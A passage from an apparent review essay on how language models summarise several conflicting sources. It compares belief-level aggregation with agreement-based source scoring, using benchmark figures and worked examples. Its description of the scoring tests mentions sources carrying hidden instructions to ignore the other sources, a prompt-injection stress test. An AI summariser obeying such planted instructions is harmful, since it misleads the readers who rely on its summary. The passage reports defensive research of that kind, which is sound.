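A model that writes while reading several pages has to settle their disagreements as it goes. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separate reading from writing in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first records each source's position on a fixed list of topics. A formula then merges these positions, and a language model turns the result into prose without deciding which views to include.

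The formula selects the set of positions with the smallest total distance from the sources. The researchers present this as an alternative to majority voting, but for a single yes-or-no question, adding the distances gives the same result as a majority vote, and only a tie produces a mixed result. In the lake example, "runoff" conflicts with one page and "overfishing" with four, so the merged position is "runoff" and the overfishing page's position is left out.

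Aghaebe and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, using seven topics such as plot and pacing. Another language model rated each summary from 1 to 10, and the table gives its ratings for how well the summaries preserved disagreement. In the comparison method, the model combined the reviews as it wrote.

| Model | Combined while writing | Merged before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
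| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging first greatly helped the two Llama models, whose summaries were incomplete or unusable without it, but made little difference to the Qwen models. GPT-5's summaries preserved disagreement less well, though they were rated higher for reporting each opinion accurately and staying grounded in the reviews. The strongest model therefore gained little from the method, which discards everything outside seven topics. The method also adds a reading step for every source, and this test used a much larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, for that step.

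Film reviews have no correct answer, and the researchers didn't ask the models for their prior opinions of the films. The merging formula doesn't use the model's memory, so it would lose a correct remembered answer when most pages are wrong. Memory could still affect how the model records each source's position, but a person can check that record against the page.

### Scoring sources by agreement

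An agent can also filter its sources before it writes. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a method that keeps only the sources that agree with the others in an informative way. The method randomly splits the sources into two groups, drafts a summary from each group and breaks the drafts into individual claims. It then scores each source by checking whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't mention the claims from the other group's draft, so a source can't influence the claims used to score it.

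The score is the rate at which two sources agree about the same claim, minus the rate at which their verdicts match on different claims. Suppose half of a long list of claims are true. Two pages that judge every claim correctly always agree about the same claim, but their verdicts on different claims match only about half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two pages that deny every claim score 1 − 1 = 0, because their verdicts match even on different claims. Under the researchers' assumptions, a website that wants to appear in the summary does best by reporting honestly.

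Jiang and colleagues tested the method with seven sources per question. Five gave the correct answer, one was deceptive, and one contained hidden instructions to ignore the others. Filtering raised accuracy from 25.1% to 72.3% on Natural Questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on the *ClashEval* questions. When they added four empty pages that contradicted every claim, accuracy was 74.2% with this filter and 9.5% with a similar one that scored sources by simple majority.

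These sources suited the method well. The five correct ones were all versions of the same reference text, so they agreed with each other. The low starting scores were partly due to the hidden instructions. The filter also tended to exclude the shortest correct source, whose average score was below the cut-off on both sets of questions.

In a small test of 43 questions, using real web pages with hidden instructions added, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. The scores separated the sources less clearly in this test, with the deceptive source averaging 0.047 and the weakest truthful one 0.049. In the main experiments, the whole process cost about $0.07 per question with a small Gemini model.

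Copied pages are a serious weakness because two pages that reprint the same press release, like two careful pages, agree on the same claims and not on unrelated ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier step has removed near-duplicates, but the detector that Metales and colleagues used missed all of their reworded articles. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition covered only exact copies.

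The researchers note that the method also has no basis for preferring one source over ten that agree on a different answer, unless someone gives the one source extra weight for its reputation. If four pages give overfishing as the cause and only the environment agency's page gives runoff, the unweighted filter could remove the agency's page before the model writes anything. The report would then fail the disclosure test even if the model had no preference for its remembered answer.

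The method can either ignore the model's memory or treat it as another source. Treating it as a source could protect a correct memory, but it would count the same evidence twice if the model had learned its answer from pages like those it is reading. Jiang and colleagues did not test this option. They also didn't collect closed-book answers, although *ClashEval* was designed to test conflicts between documents and memory.

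### When the remembered answer is right

CD2 weakens the influence of memory, while merging and unweighted source scoring can ignore it. All three can therefore correct a model when its memory is wrong and mislead it when its memory is right. Suppose a method corrects 30% of answers when the model's memory is wrong and spoils 10% when it is right. If memory is right on 80 of 100 questions, the method corrects 6 answers and spoils 8. It corrects more answers than it spoils only if memory is right on less than 75% of questions.

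Researchers would therefore need to test each remedy on both kinds of question and count how many wrong answers it corrected, how many correct answers it made wrong, and how many reports still mentioned the dissenting pages.

Some of these methods already produce records that would help readers. Merging creates a list of each source's position, and source scoring creates a list of the pages it removed. A report on the lake could include such a list next to its conclusion, so readers would know that four of the five pages blamed runoff, whichever cause the report favoured.
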